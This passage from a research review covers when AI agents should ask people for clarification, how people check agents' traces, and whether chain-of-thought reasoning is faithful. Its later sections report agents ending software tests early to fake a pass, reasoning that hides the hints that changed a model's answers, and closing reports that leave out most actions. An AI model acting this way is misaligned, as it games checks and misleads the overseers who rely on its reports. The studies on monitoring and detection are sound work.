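| 3 | 7.9% | 0.24 | Yes |
| 4 | 4.3% | 0.13 | Yes |
| 5 | 2.2% | 0.07 | No |

The agent therefore gives up searching after five failures. When it should submit the question depends on κ. If κ is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while it waits. It should ask after one failure if κ is 3, after three if κ is 8, and after six if κ is 60. When κ is 60, it searches longer than it would with a question already waiting, because finding the answer also avoids the large interruption cost.

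### Why other work can be a reason to ask sooner

An agent has more reason to ask when it has other work to do, because it can do that work while the person answers, whereas searching for the answer itself would take time away from it. The purchasing agent should sometimes ask about the delivery time immediately and calculate supplier costs while it waits. If it has nothing left to calculate, it would do better to check the earlier orders before asking.

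The table shows the model's expected costs when w = κ = η = 1, a = 0.5, c = 0.1 and p = 0.5, and when one search shows whether the records contain the answer. An agent that asks first still searches if the person is busy.

| Other work left | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period | 3.60 | 3.55 |

Asking first saves the busy agent only 0.05, or about 1%, but raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. If η were above 1.2 instead of 1, searching first would again be the better choice, so a company that underestimates the value of its staff's time could easily get this decision wrong.

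The same pattern appears when agents can search repeatedly. One more unit of work increased the optimal number of human answers in at least 88% of the settings Wang and colleagues examined. They conclude that the number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it uses human attention.

### Several agents, one person

When one person oversees several agents, answering one question delays the others. Wang and colleagues use three tasks to show that no priority score based on a question's own urgency and the chance of finding its answer elsewhere can always be right.

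Task A is urgent. Each period of delay costs 4, and a search has a 75% chance of finding the answer. For Task B, delay costs 1 per period and a search has a 10% chance. For Task C, delay costs 0.5 per period and a search has no chance, so only the person can resolve it. The person is always available but answers one question per period. A search costs 0.01, and submitting and answering a question cost 0.05 each.

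| Tasks waiting | Answer A first | Answer B first | Answer C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

With only A and B waiting, the person should answer A first, by a margin of 0.035. If C is also waiting, the person should answer B first, even though A and B haven't changed. Answering A first leaves a 90% chance that the search for B fails and C has to wait behind B, which adds an expected 0.45. If the person answers B first, C waits behind A only 25% of the time, which adds 0.125. A score calculated separately for each task can't produce both orders.

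The best order therefore depends on the whole set of tasks, but the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of agents. Wang and colleagues propose a Pairwise Coordination Policy that considers two tasks at a time. It starts from the lowest expected cost of each task if it had a person to itself, V_i, and of each pair of tasks sharing one person, V_ij. The price of sharing is then

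Δ_ij = V_ij − V_i − V_j.

For example, suppose two tasks have delay costs of 4 and 1, both need a human answer, and neither has other work left. If the person is available half the time, the less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, so the pair has an added cost of 2. The sum of all the single-task costs and the added costs for all pairs estimates the cost of the whole set. In each period, a central controller chooses the searches, work and questions that minimise the immediate cost plus this estimate of future costs. With 48 tasks, there are 1,128 pairs, and each decision takes about 44 milliseconds on a personal computer.

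On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the policy's cost was 0.07% above the optimum on average and 1.87% above it in the worst case. Its average cost was 18% lower than for asking about everything in order of urgency, 29% lower than for searching once and then asking, and 31% lower than for asking in random order.

Most of that saving comes from weighing searching against asking for each agent, rather than from coordinating the agents. On average, the pairwise policy's cost was only 1.1% lower than that of a policy that makes this comparison but ignores the queue for the person. The difference grew to 12.1% in simulations with 48 tasks. Someone running three or four agents would get most of the benefit from a sensible rule applied to each agent separately.

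Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol carry out purchasing tasks, with a scripted person answering its questions. The agents chose the right supplier every time. When searches were expensive and the person was available only a quarter of the time, the pairwise policy cost an average of 11.2% less than the one that ignored the queue. The saving varied widely across the ten sets of tasks (standard deviation 27.2%), but the average is close to the 9.4% that the model predicts. When searches were expensive and the person was always available, the two policies cost exactly the same.

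These results assume that the controller knows p, α and a, that every human answer is correct, and that every successful search finds the right information. In simulations, moderate errors in the probabilities usually did little damage, raising the average gap from the optimum from 0.10% to at most 0.74%, but one set of tasks ended up 10.3% above the optimum. The model also ignores fatigue, treating a person's fiftieth answer as no more of a burden than the first.

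A bigger omission is that the agents never guess. A real agent that doesn't know which cabin the customer wants can pick one, and it may not realise it has guessed.

### Can agents tell when something is missing?

*Ambig-SWE*, a study of coding agents, divides asking for clarification into three steps: noticing that the instructions are incomplete, asking a targeted question, and using the answer. An agent can fail at any step, and a low success rate alone doesn't show which one.

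Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, hid three to five essential pieces of information in each of 300 database and coding tasks. Some details were missing, some were ambiguous and some contradicted each other. The agent could question a simulated person, who supplied a hidden detail only when asked about it. The researchers tested each agent with all the information provided from the start, and again when it had to decide what to ask. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

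Each cell gives the result for database tasks, then for coding tasks.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Share of questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% / 67% | 5% / 2% | 14% / 24% | 55% / 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% / 67% | 17% / 1% | 23% / 27% | 54% / 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% / 85% | 35% / 5% | 59% / 36% | 36% / 48% |
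| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% / 69% | 39% / 9% | 61% / 35% | 54% / 26% |

The two OpenAI models mostly asked too few questions. Claude Opus 4.6 found more of the gaps in database tasks, but in coding tasks about three-quarters of its questions were irrelevant and it still missed most of the gaps.

Trinh and colleagues combine the last two columns into a score called Ask-F1, which penalises both faults. If P is the share of questions that are relevant and R is the share of gaps the agent asks about, the score is 2PR/(P + R). If an agent asks about 80% of the gaps but only 8% of its 50 questions are relevant, it scores 14.5%.

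The benchmark overstates how much missing information would hurt performance on an ordinary workload. The researchers kept only tasks that agents could almost never solve without asking, and a single unresolved gap makes an agent fail the task. An agent with a 61% chance of finding each of four gaps, independently, would find all four only 14% of the time. In everyday work, many missing details have an obvious default or don't matter. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may ask better questions. Still, weak coding ability can't explain a drop this large, because the same models solved most of these tasks when they had the information.

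Agents also don't always ask for help when they notice a problem. In 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as problems of alignment with the task, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. Using a separate agent to spot gaps in the instructions may help. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) reports that a system designed this way solved 69.4% of coding tasks with incomplete instructions, compared with 61.2% for a single agent, both using Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system with the separate agent also asked fewer questions on simple tasks than on complex ones.

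### Calibration

An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate. Poor calibration leads an agent to misestimate the value of asking. If the rebooking agent's stated confidence is 99% but its success rate is only 90%, it will value the customer's answer at $1 instead of $10 and skip a question it should have asked.

A single confidence figure can also combine different kinds of uncertainty. According to Wang and colleagues, Suri and colleagues separate uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty in the model's own predictions. Asking the customer settles which cabin to book, but it won't help an agent that is unsure how to use the airline's database. *CLAIM* (2026) found that a statistical measure of the model's uncertainty and the model's own judgement of whether a request was ambiguous each caught things the other missed.

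### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can correct for unreliable confidence scores. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) used it in KnowNo, a system in which language models plan a robot's actions. In the paper's example, a robot is told to put a bowl in the microwave but not which bowl, and the wrong one could start a fire.

The method starts with past tasks for which the right action is known, and developers record the score the model gave that action in each task. For the robot to be right 90% of the time, they choose a cutoff that about 90% of those scores exceed. On a new task, the robot keeps every option that scores above the cutoff. If one option remains, it acts. Otherwise, it asks for help.

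If the model is often confidently wrong, it will have given many right answers low scores, so the cutoff falls. More options then pass the cutoff on each new task, so the robot asks more questions instead of making more mistakes. In experiments, KnowNo reached its target success rates with 10% to 24% less human help than the methods it was compared with.

The guarantee holds only if new tasks resemble the ones used to set the cutoff and the right action is among the listed options. It applies to the average over all tasks, so the robot could still do badly on one unusual type. The method also fixes a success rate regardless of how much a question burdens the user or how much damage an error would do. It suits a robot choosing between bowls better than an agent writing software, because nobody can list all the software agent's possible actions in advance.

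### Asking an agent how sure it is

An agent can also examine its own reasoning before it reports its confidence. ARIA, the system described in *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), does this. After reaching a provisional answer, the agent answers a fixed set of questions about its assumptions, its knowledge and similar past cases. It then rates its confidence as high, moderate or low. If the rating is moderate or low, it asks an expert, provided it has questions left in its budget. It stores what the expert says, with its date, in a knowledge base and marks older rules that the new information contradicts.

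In a test on 11,846 cases from the payment service TikTok Pay, ARIA had to decide whether a user was the same person as someone on a watchlist. Only 156 were true matches. With GPT-4o and 1,000 questions, ARIA found 89.1% of the true matches and correctly cleared 80.3% of the other users. A simpler system that asked whenever its confidence score was low reached 87.2% and 78.5% with the same number of questions. ARIA therefore found three more matches and wrongly flagged about 200 fewer users.

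With no limit on questions, ARIA asked 3,121 and still got about 1,400 cases wrong. If expert help led to the right answer in every case it asked about, all the errors were among the roughly 8,700 cases where it reported high confidence, and about 16% of those were wrong. Self-questioning made the confidence ratings somewhat more useful, but with this older model, high confidence was still far from a safe reason not to ask.

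### Learning when to ask for help

Developers can also train an agent to decide when to ask. *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes HILA, in which several agents work on a problem together and each chooses whether to endorse another agent's solution, create a new one or defer to an expert. Training rewards an agent for a correct result but applies a small penalty for creating a solution and a larger one for deferring. The developers also train the underlying model on the expert's answers, so that it can solve more problems by itself.

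The results below are for Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and general knowledge questions (MMLU).

| Training | GSM8K: correct | GSM8K: deferred | MMLU: correct | MMLU: deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 29% | 68.3% | 19% |
| When to defer | 88.4% | 26% | 70.5% | 15% |
| When to defer, plus the expert's answers | 89.9% | 17% | 73.6% | 5% |

Training the agents to decide when to defer cut the number of requests slightly without reducing accuracy. Learning from the expert's answers cut requests more, because the agents then needed less help. HILA also beat other systems of agents, but the comparison favours HILA because those systems had no access to the expert's answers. The "expert" was another language model, GPT-4o-mini, so the study doesn't show how well the method would work with people.

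An agent can't learn a customer's unstated preference through practice, so for gaps like this, training has to improve the questions it asks. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of gaps found. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with coding tasks and vice versa, though each test set had only 30 tasks. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* similarly rewards questions that narrow down what the user wants, rather than ones that only sound polite or fluent.

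### Does it matter when the answer arrives?

Agents often can't tell what information is missing until they look at the data, so an agent that asks all its questions before starting may miss some gaps, even if early answers prevent wasted work. For example, a requirement to count "quick" pit stops may look clear until the agent finds that nothing in the data defines "quick". Trinh and colleagues found that the share of gaps Claude Opus 4.6 asked about in database tasks fell from 61% to 11% when it had no access to the database or its documentation.

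In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much waiting for missing information hurts agents' performance. They supplied the information automatically at different points in the run, whether or not the agent had noticed it was missing. The agents couldn't ask questions, so the results separate the effect of timing from the ability to ask. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts.

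| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% of the run | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Supplied from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool-use tasks | 40 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 80 |
| Data source, tool-use tasks | 33 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 57 |
| Goal, coding tasks | 46 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 83 |
| Data source, coding tasks | 63 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 83 |

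In the tool-use tasks, an agent that learned the goal early did almost as well as one that knew it from the start, but most of the benefit was lost if the agent learned it 30% of the way through the run or later. Information about which data to use helped less at the start, but its value declined more gradually. A wrong goal affects nearly everything an agent does, whereas a missing data source affects only the steps that use the data, and the agent may find it by exploring.

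In Gulati and colleagues' coding results, agents did much better with the missing information than without it, even when they received it 90% of the way through the run. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that clarification after the halfway point is worse than none. Part of the reason may be that some coding tasks took only one action, so the late information arrived at the same time as the early information. Each row covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, and the tool-use runs were 6 to 20 actions long, which puts the 10% mark at the first or second action. The results support checking the goal early, but they don't establish a deadline that applies to every kind of task.

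When the models could choose whether to ask, they rarely asked that early. Gulati and colleagues ran 300 sessions on simulated office tasks from *LHAW* (2026), each with something missing. Agents in these tasks know that they may ask but don't have to. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through the run, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through.

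The researchers describe GPT-5.2 as asking too much, but it asked in half of a set of incomplete tasks, which isn't excessive in itself. It completed 3% of its sessions successfully, against 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is better evidence that its questions were poor, though the two models also differ in other ways. A test for unnecessary questions also needs tasks with nothing missing. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) includes such tasks by removing details from only half of its shopping and household tasks, so an agent that always asks is wrong as often as one that never does.

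## Does showing the agent's work help people find its errors?

When an agent guesses instead of asking, someone has to find the guess afterwards. The agent's record of its run, called the trace, is supposed to make that possible. For example, a customer who can see that the agent searched only business-class fares should spot the mistake sooner than one who sees only the finished booking.

Showing the agent's work helps people find its errors only if checking the work takes less effort than redoing the task. A person given an agent's answer can accept it, check it or do the task again. If the trace takes as long to read as the task takes to do, a careful person will redo the task and a busy one will accept the answer unchecked.

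### Early experiments with explanations

Many early experiments on simpler AI systems found that people made better decisions when the AI explained its recommendations. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in those experiments was more accurate alone than the person and AI were together. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would therefore have improved their results, even if they had stopped evaluating its recommendations.

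Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as the words in the review that most influenced the AI.

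On the beer reviews, people alone got 82% right and the AI alone got 84%. Together they got 89% when people saw the AI's confidence score and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over the confidence score alone in any of the three tasks. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and the logic questions they made people less accurate when it was wrong. Researchers call this acceptance of wrong outputs overreliance.

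Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that people in such experiments had little reason to check, because reading an explanation of a logic question takes about as much effort as answering it. To vary that effort, they ran five experiments in which a total of 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. The AI picked one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

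Drawing the route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares) but not in the smaller ones, where people could easily find the exit themselves. Listing the same route in words ("left, up, right") didn't help. When the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw that version. Overreliance also fell when the bonus for a correct answer was 50 cents instead of one cent. People checked more when checking was easy or a correct answer paid more, which suggests that they overrely partly because they choose to save effort.

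*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. The paper's model is a class of computing problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. For example, a person can quickly check a proposed route through a maze. But a judge who reads a list of the facts that most influenced a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend still doesn't know whether the prediction is right.

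Fok and Weld listed 29 earlier results. In five of them, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five the person and the AI did better together than either alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened without the explanation. But Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were published, so the pattern supports their theory but isn't an independent test of it.

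Some explanations also let a person check only part of what they need to. If a proposed route through a maze crosses a wall, the person can see that the route is wrong, but can't tell from it whether the maze has an exit. Similarly, a screenshot can confirm that a flight costs $200 without showing whether there was a cheaper one.

### Three studies of an agent's trace

An agent's trace is harder to check than a route through a maze because the trace is long and the error could be anywhere in it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of how people check the traces of Magentic-UI, the Microsoft agent described earlier.

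In the first study, mentioned earlier, people ran three tasks at once and could read the whole trace and step in at any time. Even so, 1 of 9 completed attempts to order a pizza went wrong, as did 5 of 10 attempts to collect recipes and 10 of 12 attempts to calculate what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer.

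Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. The agent had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. Participants described the trace as long and repetitive, and several looked mainly at the final result.

In the second study, the researchers replaced the long trace with three kinds of summary but kept the full trace available. A flowchart showed the agent's actions in order. A citation summary explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A specification listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met.

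| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The specification did best but took longest. Its 26-point lead over the flowchart comes from only six judgements out of 23, and each summary was tested on a different set of three tasks, so the specification's tasks may have been easier. Participants liked the specification best on average, but thought the full trace was better for checking because it had more detail.

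The third study tested an interface that combined the full trace with a specification. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each checked eight finished tasks, four with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g (95% confidence interval) |
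|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per task | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time per task when the person found the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when the person missed the error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The averages in the paper imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from a drop in false alarms, from two to none. The new interface therefore helped people find errors faster but did not help them find more, and it made them more confident about the errors they missed.

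### What 12 people can show

Hedges' g is the measure used in the meta-analyses of human–AI pairs. If s is the typical spread of individual scores and J is a correction for small samples, then

g = J × (average with the new interface − average with the old one) / s.

People who found an error took 41 seconds (15%) less with the new interface. Individual times typically varied by about 62 seconds. Dividing −41 by 62 gives an effect size of about −0.67, and multiplying by the correction of 0.97 gives −0.65, which by convention is a medium effect.

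The confidence intervals are wide. The interval for accuracy runs from a moderate harm to a large benefit, so the study can't establish whether the interface helps people judge answers correctly. The interval for the time taken to find errors includes zero. In the table, only the interval for the rise in misplaced confidence excludes zero, and only barely. The calculations for found and missed errors treat several judgements by the same person as if they came from different people, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

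The first study, with 12 participants, is good evidence that people overlook small errors that spoil the result, but weak evidence of how often they do. If a flaw in a trace misleads a quarter of all users, the chance that it misleads at least one of 12 is 1 − 0.75¹², or 97%. All the participants worked for a large technology company and had experience with agents, so other users might well miss more.

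The researchers also wrote the checklists and highlights by hand. An automated version would make mistakes of its own, and would need separate testing.

### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". But a logical plan is weak evidence that the answer is right if wrong answers usually come from logical plans too.

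Suppose half of an agent's answers are right, and the agent had a sensible-looking plan for 95% of the right answers and 85% of the wrong ones. A person who sees a sensible-looking plan should raise their estimate that the answer is right from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.85), or 53%. In the Microsoft studies, the agent mostly made mistakes in carrying out the plan. In the recipe task, for example, it usually failed because it didn't scroll down to the recipes it needed. A flowchart with the step "search the website for recipes" looks the same whether or not the agent scrolled down.

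People also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Correct arithmetic is reassuring, but the result can still be wrong if one of the prices is a guess.

Missing steps are especially hard to notice because the trace contains nothing to object to. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read one piece of AI reasoning that led to a moral judgement about a picture and a short scenario. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the rest contained a planted error. Participants reported an error in 69% of cases with a contradiction and 66% with an invented detail, but only 39% with a missing step. They also reported an error in 16% of cases with sound reasoning.

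Missing steps were the most common fault in six AI models' reasoning when no errors were planted in it. Models that checked the same examples also overlooked missing steps far more often than other faults, so adding an AI reviewer may not catch the omissions that people miss. The exact rates may not apply to agents, because whether a moral argument lacks a step is more debatable than whether an agent opened a web page.

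The summary an agent writes at the end of a task leaves out most of its actions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' closing reports with their action logs in thousands of real coding sessions and found that the reports mentioned about one action in 11. Some omission is reasonable, since few developers want to read about every file an agent opened. But the share was no different in sessions that later needed human correction, so developers can't treat a sparse report as a warning. Whether the reported actions happened as described is a separate problem.

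### Reasoning, sources and tone

Language models can produce a fluent explanation for almost any answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested several kinds of explanation, using problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each participant judged whether eight answers were correct, when half were wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. There were 25 participants for each kind of explanation.

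| Shown with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against an answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures suggest that the full reasoning also helped, since it raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Participants judged 60% of answers correctly with either format. The arguments for and against are the better choice when accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. Each figure comes from only about 100 judgements, so a seven-point difference could easily be chance.

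None of the formats raised people's accuracy far above the 50% they would have achieved by guessing. The verification theory predicts this, because the participants didn't know enough to check the reasoning. Those who found the full reasoning helpful accepted 87% of the answers they saw, and 44% of the accepted answers were wrong.

Sources give people something to check even when they don't know the subject. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a language model that was wrong half the time. Adding an explanation to the model's answer increased the share who followed it from 67% to 78% when it was right, but also from 78% to 83% when it was wrong. Adding links to sources instead increased the share to 73% when the answer was right and cut it to 68% when it was wrong.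 Participants answered about 45% of questions correctly with neither, 48% with an explanation and 53% with sources.

Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked a link. When the model was wrong, people who clicked got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. People who clicked also spent about twice as long on the question. They may have been more careful in general, so the difference in accuracy may not be due entirely to the links. With both an explanation and sources, 77% of people still followed wrong answers.

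A flawed explanation can help people notice a wrong answer, but only if the flaw is visible. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers visibly contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures that put the share at about half. People followed the wrong answer 70% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent.

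The wording of the reasoning also affects whether people report errors. Park and colleagues wrote some of the reasoning in a confident tone, with phrases such as "it is evident that". Compared with neutral wording, this cut the odds that a reader would report an error by about 39%. If half of readers would report an error when the wording was neutral, about 38% would report it when the wording was confident. Readers' agreement with the verdict and their stated trust hardly changed, so a survey of trust would have missed the effect. Cautious wording helps only if the agent uses it where its reasoning is more likely to be wrong.

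### Designs that make checking cheaper

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) obtained one of the clearest improvements by changing only how the reasoning was displayed. They asked 125 people to check ten solutions each to school maths problems and identify the faulty step in any wrong ones. With ordinary text, participants were right 73.5% of the time and averaged 65 seconds. With an interactive diagram that linked each number to the calculations that used it, they were right 85.6% of the time and averaged 58 seconds.

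A simpler version kept the text but showed one step at a time beside a list of the facts in the question, with matching numbers in the same colour. Participants who used it were right 80.6% of the time, so more than half of the gain didn't require a diagram. Both designs probably helped because people didn't have to trace where each number came from and only had to check simple arithmetic.

This was a favourable test, though. Nine in ten of the solutions in the pool contained a planted error, so participants had good reason to look hard and few chances to raise a false alarm. The solutions also had only four to seven steps, whereas an agent's trace can be far longer and most of its steps may be correct.

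Stating the agent's assumptions also makes checking easier. A user has to read the trace closely, and know that residence affects the price, to discover that the agent has treated a family as living outside Washington State. If the agent lists the assumption, the family can correct it at once, because they know where they live. Participants in the Microsoft studies praised these lists, and two used them to find errors. But the studies didn't test the lists separately from the rest of the interface, and an agent can't list an assumption it hasn't identified.

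The ticks beside the requirements may have had the opposite effect. In the third study, the researchers assigned them based on the agent's own account, so a requirement it wrongly claimed to have met still got a green tick. A tick makes it easy to accept a judgement instead of making one, which may explain some of the misplaced confidence. Marking what the agent couldn't find seems more useful. One participant preferred the specification for this reason, saying the other summaries conveyed unjustified confidence.

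Linking a claim to evidence works best when the evidence doesn't come from the agent's own description. In the one failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three items in the basket, but the basket held only two. For *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of coding agents. These users also had doubts about agents' summaries, and preferred a record of observable actions. The researchers built VibeTrace, which draws the recorded actions as an interactive diagram and lets the user return to an earlier step and correct it. Users understood runs better and diagnosed errors more accurately and quickly with it than with ordinary logs. This is compatible with the poor result for flowcharts, because VibeTrace lets users open the details of each step, and diagnosing an error is easier than noticing one in a run that seems to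 have succeeded.

The effort of checking also depends on who does it. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) cites a survey in which less experienced developers reported both the largest productivity gains from coding agents and the most difficulty reviewing the agents' output. An expert may be able to check a list of changed lines in a minute, but the same list may be useless to a beginner, who might learn more from running the program on a few examples with known answers.

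## Can the agent's explanation be believed, and does explainability cost accuracy?

A person who reads an agent's whole trace can still reach the wrong conclusion if the trace misrepresents the run. Agents may show users a log of actions, the reasoning the model wrote as it worked, and an explanation it wrote afterwards. These can appear in the same window, but they are not equally good evidence.

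### What each record can prove

The software around the model writes the log. In the flight rebooking, a log would show which fares the agent searched for, what the airline's database returned and which booking the agent changed. This is strong evidence of what happened if the software records the tool calls directly instead of copying the agent's description of them. But a log doesn't show why the agent acted, so an agent that misread the request and one that guessed the cabin could leave identical logs.

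Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is text that a model generates before it acts or answers. The model's later output builds on this text, so the reasoning can help cause an action. If the agent wrote that the customer hadn't named a cabin and that it would keep business class, a reviewer learns that it noticed the gap and guessed. The reviewer learns much less from reasoning that doesn't mention the cabin, because things a model never writes down can also influence it.

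Users often see only a summary of this reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) gives two reasons why developers withhold the original: competitors could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

If a user asks an agent why it booked business class, the agent writes its explanation after the booking, so the explanation can't have influenced the choice. A reviewer can check the explanation's factual claims against the log, but can't use the log to confirm why the agent chose business class.

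An agent's reasoning can be useful to a reviewer even if it isn't a complete account. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is whether a person or another model monitoring the agent can use its reasoning to detect dangerous actions. In OpenAI research from 2025, described in Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), a monitor that saw only an agent's actions caught 60% of the cases where the agent ended software tests early to fake a pass. A monitor that also read the reasoning caught 95%.

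### Planting a hint

Researchers can't look inside a model and read off its reasons, so they change something in the question and see whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the change. The most common test has four steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
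3. Keep the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of these switches in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports a rate of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a larger version with 12 open-weight models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

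DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its acknowledgement rate rose from 39% to 74.8%. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement, so the rise doesn't show that reasoning became more faithful between 2025 and 2026.

The definition matters a great deal. Young scored the same reasoning in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other accepted any matching keyword and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of models.

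| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, keywords first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's data includes an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

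The difference is clearest with the professor hint. Nearly all the reasoning mentioned the professor, but only about half presented the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. A reviewer who searches a trace for a suspicious word would find it in the other half too, where the argument seems to reach the answer independently.

The models acknowledged the hint far less often in their final answers than in their reasoning (28.6% against 87.5%, by a rough keyword count). For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 0% and 93%. Young concludes that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement, but the models were asked to select an answer, not to list what had influenced them. Either way, a user who reads only the answer misses most of the disclosures.

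### Limits of the hint test

The hint may not have caused some of the switched answers. Young ran each question only once without the hint, and a model can change its answer for other reasons. In those cases, reasoning that didn't mention the hint would be faithful, but the test would count it as a failure.

Following a hint also takes almost no reasoning, so a model can do it without writing anything down. Complicated sabotage may be harder to plan that way. A low score on the hint test is therefore good evidence that a model's written reasoning omits simple influences on its answer, but weaker evidence that an agent could hide a long plan.

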